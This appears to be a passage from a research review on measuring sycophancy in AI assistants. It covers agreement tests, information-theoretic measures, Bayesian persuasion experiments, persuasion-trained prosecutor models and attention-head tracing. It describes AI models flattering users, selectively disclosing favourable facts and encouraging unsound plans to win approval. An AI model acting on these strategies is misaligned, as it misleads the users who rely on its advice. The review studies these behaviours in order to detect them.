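| First assistant | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Second assistant | 100% | 50% | 75% | 67% | 0% |

Both assistants get the same score on an agreement test, although a user learns nothing from the first and a good deal from the second. Comparing their answers with and without the user's view may not distinguish them either. Suppose that when the user gives no opinion, the first assistant calls a random half of the plans sound, and the second judges every plan correctly. Half the plans are sound, so both assistants say "sound" 50 percent of the time, and adding the user's view raises that rate by 25 points for both.

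### Mutual information and Blackwell's ordering

Mutual information measures how much a reply reduces the user's uncertainty about the state, on average. If she thinks the plan is sound with probability x, her uncertainty in bits is

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

which is 1 at even odds and 0 when she is certain. The mutual information is her uncertainty before the reply minus her average uncertainty after it. The first assistant leaves her at even odds whatever it says, so it conveys nothing. For the second assistant, the calculation is

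1 − (0.75 × H(0.67) + 0.25 × H(0)) = 1 − 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.31 bits

An honest assistant that knew the state would convey 1 bit.

To calculate this, an experimenter has to know which plans are sound. She can then also measure accuracy, which is 50 percent for the first assistant and 75 percent for the second. But equally accurate assistants can convey different amounts of information. A third assistant that endorses 75 percent of sound plans and 25 percent of unsound ones is as accurate as the second but conveys only 0.19 bits.

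But advice that carries more bits isn't always more useful. Suppose that success and failure differ by $100,000, as in the café example, and a user should go ahead only if she is at least 70 percent sure of success. The third assistant's encouragement makes her 75 percent sure, and its advice is worth $2,500 to her on average. The second assistant's encouragement makes her only 67 percent sure, so its advice is worth nothing to her. For a user who needs to be only 30 percent sure, the second assistant is better because its discouragement is never wrong. Its advice is worth $7,500 to her on average, compared with $2,500 for the third assistant's.

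One disclosure policy is at least as informative as another if someone could reproduce the second policy by adding noise to the first policy's messages, without looking at the state again. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that this is true exactly when every user, whatever her payoffs, does at least as well with the first policy as with the second. Anyone could imitate the first assistant by ignoring the second assistant's messages and agreeing at random 75 percent of the time, so no user would do worse by switching to the second assistant. Neither the second assistant nor the third is a noisy version of the other, so Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank them.

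The second assistant's policy also wins the most approval from users who start at even odds and approve once they reach a probability of two thirds. If those users also act at two thirds, the policy's 0.31 bits are worth nothing to them, as with the café owner. An experimenter should therefore report both how many bits the advice carries and what it is worth for a stated decision.

Sorting replies into "agrees" and "disagrees" also discards the rest of their content, including which considerations the assistant mentions, so the measured information is a minimum for what the replies convey. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a language model to check directly, in 10,022 conversations, whether the chatbot raised different considerations depending on which option the participant leaned toward. It treated agreement and flattery as secondary measures. Later considerations depend on what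 the participant says, so the paper also scored the chatbot's first replies to 60 standard opening messages, two for each of 30 decisions.

### When the user's opinion is evidence

A second problem with agreement tests is that the user may know something. Suppose an assistant has no idea whether a plan is sound, and users who make this kind of plan judge it correctly 70 percent of the time. When such a user says her plan is sound, the assistant should become 70 percent sure that it is. If it has to give a best guess, it should agree with every such user, and its agreement rate would be 100 percent without any sycophancy. If the assistant already had good reason to put the chance that the plan is sound at 10 percent, her opinion should raise that to 21 percent.

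Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much of what researchers call sycophancy is a general tendency to give weight to whatever appears in the prompt. They took multiple-choice questions that four recent GPT and Claude models answered correctly, and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and even more often when the source's stated record of accuracy was better. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's. However, the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

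In another test, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that the assistant works out in each conversation whom it needs to please, but it is compatible with the persuasion view, in which training on approval has already fixed the policy. In both conditions, the researchers told the models that their score depended only on being correct, so the experiment never offered them a payoff for approval.

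A model may have a low agreement rate because it rarely changes its answers. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78 percent. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27 and 98 percent. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so Opus 5 was also rejecting useful corrections. When the researchers removed 1,000 of the weights that most supported sycophancy in two small models, the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

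*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user merely objects and how often it corrects a wrong answer when it receives a reference note. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5 percent of its correct answers and corrected 60.7 percent of its wrong ones. Qwen3-8B abandoned 17.1 percent but still corrected 53.7 percent, so a model can resist pressure without ignoring evidence. Training a model to do this is harder. Training Llama-3.1-8B to withstand pressure on a set of fact-checking questions cut unsupported changes by 32.9 percentage points, but it also cut justified corrections by 53.7 points.

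Some of the models' shift toward users' opinions is hard to explain as a response to evidence. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 models about 42,000 factual questions with correct and incorrect user opinions, phrased in 21 ways. An expert's opinion is better evidence than a novice's, yet whether the user claimed to be an expert changed accuracy by at most 0.02. The most influential phrasing was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which offers no more evidence than "I think". With wrong opinions, it lowered accuracy by 0.29, to 0.28. The models did give less weight to opinions that users said they were unsure of, which is reasonable.

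Seo and colleagues also show that a single count of changed answers is misleading, because a change may correct an error or create one. Using separate measures, they found that larger models gave up fewer correct answers when the user was wrong, but were no better at finding the right answer when both the model and the user started out wrong.

### BASIL's three conditions

BASIL, a framework that Atwell and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating without needing to know the right answer. The model first states how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule turns these numbers into the posterior that the model should hold, given its own assumptions. The model then states its actual posterior in three conditions:

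- In the abstract condition, the prompt gives the evidence and nobody's opinion.
- In the third-party condition, it adds that a person with a common first name believes the outcome is true.
- In the user condition, it adds that the user believes this.

The questions ask how a conversation will end, whether an action is morally acceptable, and whether a behaviour is acceptable in a given culture. The difference between the second and third conditions is the effect of the belief being the user's own. These are the shifts toward the stated belief, in log odds, when the researchers asked each model once for a probability:

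| Model | Abstract to third party | Third party to user | Abstract to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The first two shifts do not always add up to the third. A shift of 0.08 takes a model from 50 percent to 52 percent, and a shift of 1.16 takes it from 50 percent to 76 percent. Most of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurs when a stranger holds the belief, and the part specific to the user is less than half as large as Phi-4's. A test that only compared answers with and without the user's opinion would still rate GPT-4o mini as more sycophantic than Phi-4. These numbers depend on the method. When the researchers asked Llama 3.2 1B five times instead of once, its user-specific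 shift fell from 1.16 to 0.35.

BASIL also measures how far a model's stated posterior lies from the one implied by its own numbers. The average error across the six models was nearly the same in the abstract (0.306), third-party (0.294) and user (0.309) conditions because two effects cancelled out. The user's opinion raised GPT-4o mini's error by 0.097 when the model had already moved too far on the evidence, and lowered it by 0.104 when the model had moved too little. If the evidence justifies 80 percent and a model's estimate is 60, a user's enthusiasm that raises the estimate to 70 halves the error, even though the model has no better reason for its answer.

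This benchmark tests consistency, so a model with badly mistaken but coherent assumptions would pass. It also doesn't count the user's opinion as evidence, so if users were usually right, a model that sensibly moved toward them would appear to be making an error. The third-party condition deals with this only if the user and the stranger are equally likely to be right, which the prompts don't establish.

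Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) object in *Pander Score* that the probability a model states on request may differ from the confidence it expresses in ordinary prose. They had language models judge how strongly each user's message and each reply supported a claim, across 349 claims and 18 models. The score is the slope of the reply's log odds on the user's, multiplied by 100. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored about zero in conversation and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 28. At a score of 28, when the user goes from 50 to 90 percent sure of a claim, the reply goes from 50 to about 65 percent. Fable 5 scored 19 when the user, instead of discussing the claim, assigned a task that took it for granted.

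Botas and colleagues chose claims on which users were unlikely to know more than the model, and screened out messages that contained new evidence. This makes rational deference a less likely explanation for a high score. But an assistant that gave every claim the same lukewarm support would score zero, so a score of zero doesn't show that an assistant is informative.

### Human judgments of sycophancy

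Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) make a different criticism in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*: none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. The studies used invented user profiles, questions such as "Are you sure?", misleading keywords, misleading text about images, and language models as judges. They recommend that researchers who don't measure perception use a term such as "agreeableness bias" instead of "sycophancy".

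Later work has begun to fill the gap. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. Their ratings supported an eight-item scale with three parts, called uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People had a good impression of chatbots that seemed excited and a bad impression of obsequious ones, so they don't dislike everything the scale counts as sycophantic.

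People's perception of sycophancy can't replace a measure of information, because people can't see what an assistant left out. If a reply praised the café's busy street but omitted the rent, a reader who didn't know about the rent would find nothing sycophantic in it. But the sender-receiver model also depends on what people approve of and how much they discount an assistant's praise. Only people can supply this information, so an experiment with a simulated user has to assume both.

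### An experiment with set priors and payoffs

An experimenter can avoid guessing at priors, evidence and payoffs by setting them herself. One way to do so is as follows:

1. A program decides whether each plan is sound, with a prior probability that both the assistant and the user know.
2. It draws nine facts about the plan for the assistant to read. Each fact is favourable with probability 0.8 if the plan is sound and 0.2 if it is unsound. The majority of the facts is right 98 percent of the time, so the assistant practically knows the state.
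3. The user says she is for the plan or against it, or gives no view. The program sets how often her view is right and tells the assistant.
4. The assistant recommends that she go ahead or that she stop.
5. The user, played by a second program, knows how often the assistant gives each recommendation in each state. She works out her posterior and approves the plan if it reaches a stated threshold.
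6. The assistant earns points under a stated rule, for example one point for each approval or one for each correct recommendation.

The main result is the share of unsound plans that the assistant encourages, which would differ across four kinds of behaviour. Honest reporting means recommending whatever the facts indicate. Rational deference means combining the facts with the user's view, weighted by how often she is right. Reflexive agreement means moving toward her view however reliable it is. For illustration, we assume that a reflexively agreeing assistant endorses her view half the time when the facts contradict it. Strategic persuasion means encouraging every sound plan and as many unsound ones as the threshold formula allows.

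Unless otherwise noted in a row, the prior is 0.5, the threshold is 0.8, the user favors the plan, her view is no more accurate than a coin toss, and the assistant earns a point for each approval. The figures ignore the 2 percent of cases in which the nine facts mislead.

| What the experimenter changes | Honest reporting | Rational deference | Reflexive agreement | Strategic persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
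| Threshold, from 0.9 to 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 11% to 67% |
| Prior, from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 11% to 58% |
| User's view, from against to for | 0% | 0% | 0% to 50% | 25% |
| Points, from approvals to correct recommendations | 0% | 0% | 50% | 25% to 0% |
| Penalty for an approved unsound plan, from nothing to more than the approval is worth | 0% | 0% | 50% | 25% to 0% |
| Accuracy of the user's view, from 50% to 75%, with a single fact that is right 60% of the time and points for correct recommendations | 40% | 40% to 100% | 70% | 40% to 100% |

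Only a strategic persuader gives less false encouragement as the threshold rises. The second assistant from the opening example, which agrees with half of the users who have unsound plans, could be a reflexive agreer or a persuader facing a threshold of two thirds. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would tell them apart, because the persuader would cut its false encouragement to 11 percent and the reflexive agreer would stay at 50 percent. An assistant that simply pushed harder with sceptical users would give more false encouragement. About 120 unsound plans at each threshold would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 25 percent from one of 11 percent.

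In the main conditions, the user's view must be no more accurate than chance. If it were right 75 percent of the time, a user who favored her plan would start out 75 percent sure it was sound, and one who opposed it would start at 25 percent. A persuader would then encourage 75 percent of the first group's unsound plans and 8 percent of the second's, which an experimenter could easily mistake for reflexive agreement. The last row of the table does use an informative view, with weak evidence, because otherwise deference would look the same as honest reporting. But that row cannot distinguish deference from persuasion, since a strategic assistant that earns points for accuracy should also defer.

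The experimenter should also vary commitment. In one version, the assistant chooses its rates of encouragement before it sees any facts, the user learns those rates, and a program applies them. In the other, the assistant reads the facts and then writes whatever it likes. An assistant that earns points only for approval should follow the threshold formula in the first version and encourage every plan in the second, as in cheap talk.

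To study selective disclosure, the experimenter could replace the recommendation with a choice of three facts to show. If the assistant chose at random, all three would be favourable for fewer than 1 percent of unsound plans. If it searched for favourable facts, it could show three for 26 percent of unsound plans. Starting from even odds, a naive user who saw three favourable facts would become more than 98 percent sure of her plan. Repeating the test with users who opposed their plans would show whether the assistant looked for favourable facts or for facts that matched the user's view.

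Even a close fit to the threshold formula would not show that a model intends to manipulate users. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted a model to agree with users out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A second language model, given only the replies, identified the condition 57.8 percent of the time, but the three conditions could be separated perfectly using the first model's internal activity. This doesn't establish that the model had those motives, because its internal activity may have reflected only its instructions. Without the instructions, the separation was still 96.7 percent accurate, but the situations then involved different kinds of social pressure.

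The experiment also cannot show how an assistant behaves when nobody has stated its payoff, as in ordinary conversation. An assistant that maximises approval after being told that approval earns points may only be following instructions. The experimenter could leave the payoff unstated, but she would then have to guess the assistant's goal before she could predict its behaviour.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to combine these elements and vary the approval threshold to test for sycophancy. Hasani Balyani and colleagues come close. Their study has 39,569 responses from language models acting as senders with stated payoffs, but the game is cheap talk and has no user who approves at a threshold. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* uses Bayesian persuasion, but to study how well language models change opinions, not how they win approval. *Using Cognitive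 Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) also gives both sides a shared prior and stated payoffs, but it does so to simulate how people respond.

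## Whether models choose their signals strategically: experiments with set priors and payoffs

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave language models a number between 0 and 1 that the receiver couldn't see, a stated reason to mislead, and one message to send. The game had the same rules and squared losses as the manuscript example. The model's payoff was highest when the receiver's estimate was too high by a set amount, called the bias.

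They tested eight models at five levels of bias, with 200 numbers for each combination. Four answer directly (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B), and four are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). One prompt only stated the payoffs, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one told it that accurate and honest communication was important. Two later prompts gave hints about the theory, bringing the study to 39,569 calls. Llama broke the required format in 16.4 percent of its messages, so the researchers left it out of the averages.

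The receiver was a program that learned how each model's reports related to the true numbers by using that model's other messages. The researchers sorted the numbers into 20 equal bins and measured informativeness as mutual information, scaled from 0 (nothing revealed) to 1 (everything revealed).

| Bias | Most intervals in equilibrium | Informativeness in equilibrium | Models' informativeness | Sender's loss in equilibrium | Models' median loss |
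|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0327 | 0.0075 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0496 | 0.0163 |

As the theory predicts, informativeness fell as the bias grew, but it stayed between 1.8 and 4.5 times the equilibrium level. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than they would in equilibrium.

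### The truth plus the bias

The models usually added the bias to the true number and reported the total. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A third of the prompts stressed honesty, so nearly all the reports from those prompts must have included the bias too. Stressing honesty or payoff made almost no difference to how much the reports revealed.

The exaggeration gained the models nothing. If the number is 0.50 and the bias is 0.12, the model reports 0.62. The receiver has learned that this model's reports are 0.12 too high, so it subtracts 0.12 and settles on 0.50. The model loses 0.12 squared, or 0.0144, the same as if it had reported 0.50.

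A receiver who believed the report would have settled on 0.62, the value that gave the model its highest payoff. The best message to a naive receiver therefore includes the bias. The model wasn't told whether its receiver was naive or informed, so the results are equally consistent with a sender that intends to be transparent and one that expects to be believed. An experimenter could distinguish the two by telling the model either that the receiver will take its number at face value or that the receiver knows about the bias.

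A strategic sender might also reveal this much. Each model's weights were fixed and the receiver learned its reporting rule, so in effect the sender had a fixed policy that the receiver knew. As in the manuscript example, a sender in that position does best by revealing everything. Once the receiver had learned the offset, it had no reason to distrust exact numbers.

### Ability and inclination

To test whether the models could play the equilibrium at all, the researchers told them how many intervals it has but not where the cuts fall. They checked whether each message named a correct interval that contained the true number. Gemini 3.5 Flash did this in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in between 20 and 64 percent. None of the four models that answer directly exceeded 0.5 percent at any bias.

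The hint made the sender worse off in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. When asked what each side wanted, the reasoning models correctly identified both sides' conflicting goals in 41 of 45 trials, but they never adopted the equilibrium without the hint. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that these models were able to communicate strategically but not inclined to. They also acknowledge that strategic vagueness would not have helped the sender in this game, so the experiment can't show what the models would do if it did.

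Even the evidence for ability is uneven. The cut-points follow from a standard formula that was probably in the models' training data, so a correct answer might come from memory. The researchers therefore wrote a second set of prompts that overstated the number of intervals by two. With a bias of 0.12, for example, the prompt specified four intervals when at most two are possible. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and gave an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of its messages. No other model did so more than 2 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 mostly followed the false number, answering with labels such as "Interval 9", so its success with the correct number may have come from applying a formula to whatever number it received.

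### The faulty decoder

The first version of the analysis pointed to the opposite conclusion about ability. The program that played the receiver took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line between those numbers and the true ones. This worked for messages like "0.62". But under the hint, some messages said "Interval 7", which the program read as 7, and others said "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]", which it read as 0.51, so it fitted labels and quantities on the same scale.

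The program most visibly underrated GPT-5.5. At a bias of 0.01, the model named one of the seven correct intervals, to six decimal places, in 80 percent of its messages, but the program counted only two intervals and measured an informativeness of 0.17. After the researchers gave each type of message its own decoding rule, the count rose to six and informativeness to 0.54, almost exactly the equilibrium level.

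Separately, the method for counting intervals could never report more than two, even for a perfect equilibrium player, because it applied a penalty of 5.3 for each extra interval when the total variation to be explained was only about 17. Another decoder, which represented messages by their general meaning, couldn't recover the values of numbers, so it made nearly complete revelation look like nonsense.

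The researchers caught the main error by searching the messages directly for the correct intervals, without using a fitted model. Agreement tests that use a language model to classify replies need a similar check against the replies themselves, because a classifier can be consistent and still miss information that a user would read.

### Persuasion with a threshold

Withholding information can benefit the sender when approval has a threshold, as it does with the café owner. *Information Bargaining* put language models in games of this kind and let the sender commit to a policy. The models were prompted to be rational and self-interested, and their answers were first compared with known solutions in 62 bargaining and persuasion settings. The correlation was 0.89 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, and between 0.28 and 0.49 for three chat models.

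A correlation can be high even if every answer is off by the same amount, so the payoffs are better evidence. In the basic persuasion game, the most a sender could earn was two thirds, which is the approval rate p/t for a prior of one third and a threshold of one half. A sender reaches it by recommending every sound case and half of the unsound ones. When two copies of o3 played repeatedly and one always proposed the policy, the proposer averaged 0.66 over 12 runs, so it was recommending nearly as many unsound cases as an informed receiver would tolerate. When the two took turns proposing, the final proposer averaged 0.49.

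This experiment is good evidence that a reasoning model can find the persuasion solution when its instructions describe the game and the goal. But the experiment used only one prior and one threshold, so it doesn't show that the model gives less false encouragement to more sceptical users.

### Changing a receiver's opinion

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* replaces the abstract game with arguments about public controversies. The sender is a language model that tries to persuade the receiver, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to support a claim. The receiver rates its position from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support"), and the sender's payoff is that score, whether or not the claim is sound. The test covers 475 claims from four collections of debates, with either one or three rounds of argument.

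In the theory behind the experiment, the sender commits to a disclosure policy, but in the training set-up it doesn't. The sender is given the true state in its prompt and can then write any message, and the receiver doesn't see a policy. The experimenter also doesn't set the prior, which is the receiver model's existing confidence in the claim.

DeepSeek-R1 raised the score by 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 in three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 0.14 and 1.04, and GPT-4o gained 0.06 and 0.62. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the sizes of their gains are weak evidence about current models.

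The receiver mattered more than the sender. With Mistral-7B as the receiver, DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.48 points in a single round. But a small untrained model, Llama-3.2-3B, gained 1.21 with the same receiver, so most of that gain did not require much skill in persuasion.

The study measures gains from the receiver's starting position and doesn't compare them with the most a persuader could achieve. A simple version of the game gives a rough limit. Suppose each claim is either right or wrong, and the receiver picks the point nearest its belief on a scale from 1 (certainly wrong) to 7 (certainly right). A sender could gain by leaving the receiver's belief just high enough to round up. Against an informed receiver with accurate priors, this could add at most one point on average. DeepSeek-R1's gains of 1.27 and 1.48 are larger, so on these assumptions its receivers either began with mistaken priors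 or didn't discount for the sender's motive.

Two other results are consistent with strategic disclosure but don't establish it. Gains were generally larger when the receiver started with medium to high confidence, and the stronger senders' messages became less alike over the rounds. The paper treats this variety as a sign that the models were adapting what they disclosed. But a sender can vary its wording without controlling how much the receiver learns, and its messages can differ just because it has run out of its first arguments.

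### A slogan and a discount rule

*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) studies a sender that actually commits to a disclosure policy. A fictional clothing company sells products that are chic or functional, and durable or not durable. It shows customers an advertisement with a discount, an advertisement without one, or no advertisement. Customers can buy on sale, buy at the regular price, or not buy. The company prefers a full-price sale to a discounted one, and either to no sale. A conventional optimisation program, not the language model, chooses which signal to send for each type of product.

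The language model writes the slogan and the product description, which are the same for every product. Dütting and colleagues call this "framing". It carries no information about any particular product, but it can change the prior a customer uses to interpret the discount. GPT-5.2 estimates that prior, and another model checks that the text makes no false claims.

In a test of the estimates, 55 people compared pairs of product types after reading a real company's slogan and description. Their answers implied beliefs very close to GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 then improved on the original text over repeated attempts, and Claude reached the higher score. Neither reached the benchmark, the score that would be possible if words could induce any belief. The improvement is an estimate, because GPT-5.2 judged how customers would react to the new slogans.

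The persuasion model can treat flattery as framing that raises the user's prior. Suppose an assistant tells every café owner that she is a born entrepreneur, and this raises her prior that her plan is sound from 0.6 to 0.7, although only 60 percent of such plans are sound. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant can now encourage 58 percent of unsound plans instead of 37.5 percent, and 83 percent of users approve. Only 72 percent of the encouraged plans are sound. With the café payoffs used earlier, the user loses about $6,700 on average, even though she understands the disclosure policy perfectly. Without the praise, the advice would have left her no better or worse off on average.

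Dütting and colleagues also prove that a fixed policy is fragile if the sender misjudges the prior. The café assistant that encourages 37.5 percent of unsound plans wins 75 percent approval at a prior of 0.6. If the user's prior is actually 0.59, encouragement raises her belief that the plan is sound only to 0.793, just short of her threshold, so she never approves. A sender that can adjust its policy along with the framing avoids this sudden drop. An assistant that is unsure of its users' priors therefore has reason to encourage fewer unsound plans than the threshold formula allows. In an experiment, this caution could make it look more honest than it is.

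### Prosecutors at the Old Bailey

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* comes closest to Kamenica and Gentzkow's trial example. It uses records from London's central criminal court between 1674 and 1913. The two sides have the same goals as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor and judge, but they share a prior of 0.5 that the defendant is guilty.

In the main experiments, though, the sender is a script and the language model plays the court. The script presents the evidence over three rounds, starting with either the items that help the prosecution most or those that hurt it most. A Bayesian who had seen all the evidence would reach the same belief in either order. The models reached different verdicts depending on the order, even when prompted to use Bayes' rule, so they are imperfect substitutes for the theory's rational receiver.

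A further experiment trains language models as prosecutors, with the increase in the court's belief in guilt as the reward. GPT-5-mini plays the court, following either Bayes' rule or a rule that imitates human biases. From a prior of 0.5, the largest possible increase is 0.5:

| Prosecutor | Before training | Trained on Bayesian courts | Trained on mixed courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.286 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
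| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.348 | 0.397 | 0.443 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.361 | 0.445 | 0.456 |

These averages come from 100 cases with a mixture of courts. GPT-5-mini, without such training, scored 0.406 as a prosecutor. The Llama prosecutor trained on mixed courts scored 0.491 against the courts that followed Bayes' rule, which means those courts ended up 99 percent sure of guilt on average.

No prosecutor could do this to an informed court with an accurate prior, because that court's beliefs would have to average 0.5. The court in this experiment applied Bayes' rule but took the arguments at face value, ignoring that the prosecutor had been trained to obtain convictions. It was therefore a naive user, although it calculated correctly. The prosecutor couldn't commit, but it didn't need to, because the court didn't consider how often the prosecutor would have made an equally strong case against an innocent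 person.

The persuasion studies differ most in who chooses the policy and whether the receiver knows it:

| Study | Prior | Receiver | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Information Bargaining* | Set and shared | A language model | Yes, and the model proposes the policy |
| *Towards Strategic Persuasion* | The receiver's own opinion | Llama, Mistral or Qwen | Only in the theory |
| Dütting and colleagues | Shaped by the slogan | A simulated customer | Yes, but a program chooses the policy |
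| *Using Cognitive Models* | 0.5 and shared | GPT-5-mini, when models are senders | No |

### A user's opinion inside the network

An assistant could also agree with users without calculating what it would gain by agreeing. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* looks for the parts of a network that make a model abandon a correct answer when the user states a wrong one. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each containing attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 attention heads.

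The researchers chose science questions that Llama answered correctly without a user's opinion but got wrong after a user wrote, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". They ran each question with and without the opinion, then copied the activity of selected attention heads from the run without the opinion into the other run. If this restored the correct answer, those heads had been carrying the user's influence. Copying the activity of just four heads cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100 to 13.5 percent.

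At around layer 12 of 32, the user's opinion starts to affect the position where the model will write its answer, but the model doesn't retrieve an answer until layer 17. The early heads seem to carry a pointer to the option that the user named. Moving their activity into an unrelated question had only about a fifth of the effect of moving the activity of the later heads that carry the answer itself.

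Eight of the ten most influential early attention heads were the same when the user described the answer ("the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen) instead of naming its letter. The overlap was also eight out of ten for trivia questions without options, and for objections made after the model had answered. It fell to four when the user only asked "Are you sure?", and other heads then suppressed the model's original answer. The researchers found similar mechanisms in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, though spread over more heads.

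This looks more like a reflex than a calculation about whether the user will approve. The same few heads respond to different wordings, and they do so before the model's own answer has formed. But the study didn't vary the user's prior, her threshold or the assistant's payoff, so it doesn't rule out a more strategic process in other situations. It also covers only factual questions in fairly small models. A user who asks for an opinion of her café doesn't give such a head an option to point to.

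A reflex is also compatible with the persuasion view, which concerns the policy that training selects, not how the network carries it out. The researchers compared Llama with an earlier version, from before its developer trained it to follow instructions and hold conversations. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were already present in the earlier version. In the trained version, the ten strongest had more than twice the effect (0.116 against 0.051), while the effect of the strongest heads for retrieving answers had hardly changed (0.118 against 0.117).

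So this later training strengthened an existing tendency, as we would expect from the RLHF formula. The comparison doesn't show that rewarding approval was responsible, because it covers everything the developer did between the two versions. The comparison also used a bare statement, "The answer is (B)", in place of the user's opinion, because the earlier version had no user role. It therefore shows an increase in the model's response to a stated answer, regardless of who stated it.

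### Stated payoffs and learned ones

In these games, the prompt states the sender's payoffs. An assistant's instructions seldom mention approval, so any tendency to seek it must come from training, and the payoffs learned in training can differ from those stated in a prompt. The models that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested moved toward the user's false belief even when told that only correct answers counted, so a learned habit can evidently persist even when the stated payoff doesn't reward it.

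Experiments with a stated payoff therefore test whether a model can work out what serves a goal and whether it acts on that goal when asked. The results apply most directly to assistants whose operators give them a goal, such as a shop that instructs its chatbot to sell. For an ordinary assistant, they show what it could do with a motive, but not whether it has one. A model that plays these games poorly may still have a persuasive policy, because training can produce one by trial and error even if the model could never derive it.

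The studies that train senders come closer to how an assistant acquires its habits. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion*, training with the receiver's score as the reward raised Llama-3.2-3B's average gain over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38. Its gain also rose from 1.34 to 1.67 against Mistral-7B, a receiver that was not used in training. What it learned about persuasion therefore worked on more than one receiver, although its prompts still stated the payoffs.

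In both training studies, however, the receiver stayed the same while the sender improved. Because the receiver never became more suspicious, the sender lost no credibility by overstating its case and had no reason to learn restraint. A preference model that scores an assistant's replies has the same weakness if developers don't update it as the assistant changes.

One could test a learned payoff directly by training two copies of a model on the café game without mentioning approval in the prompt. One copy would face users who believe whatever it says, and it should learn to encourage every plan. The other would face users who know its current rate of false encouragement and approve only when they are at least 80 percent sure that a plan is sound. If this copy starts out honest, its rate of encouraging unsound plans should hover around 37.5 percent, because users stop approving whenever the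 rate goes higher, and the penalty for departing from the starting model then pulls it back.

The experimenter could then raise the threshold to 0.9, as in the earlier experiment, by telling the first copy that its next users approve only at that level. A model that had learned to seek approval and understood how users grant it would cut its false encouragement to about 17 percent, while a model that had only learned a habit would not.

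## What users reward and how they decide after selected advice

The simulated users in that last experiment approve at 80 percent because the experimenter programs them to. To apply the sender-receiver models to real assistants, we need to know what people approve of and how much selected advice changes their choices. Several experiments from 2026 provide evidence on these questions, but their results seem to conflict, mainly because they compare sycophantic assistants with different alternatives.

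### Defended or condemned

AI assistants often take the user's side when asked about a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum. The forum's readers had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on average.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either defended them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own in an eight-round chat with GPT-4o. One version of the chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable"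 (instructions from Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint with the same title).

The table shows how many points higher or lower people answered, on scales of about seven points, when the reply defended them:

| Measure | Imagined quarrel, first study | Imagined quarrel, second study | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
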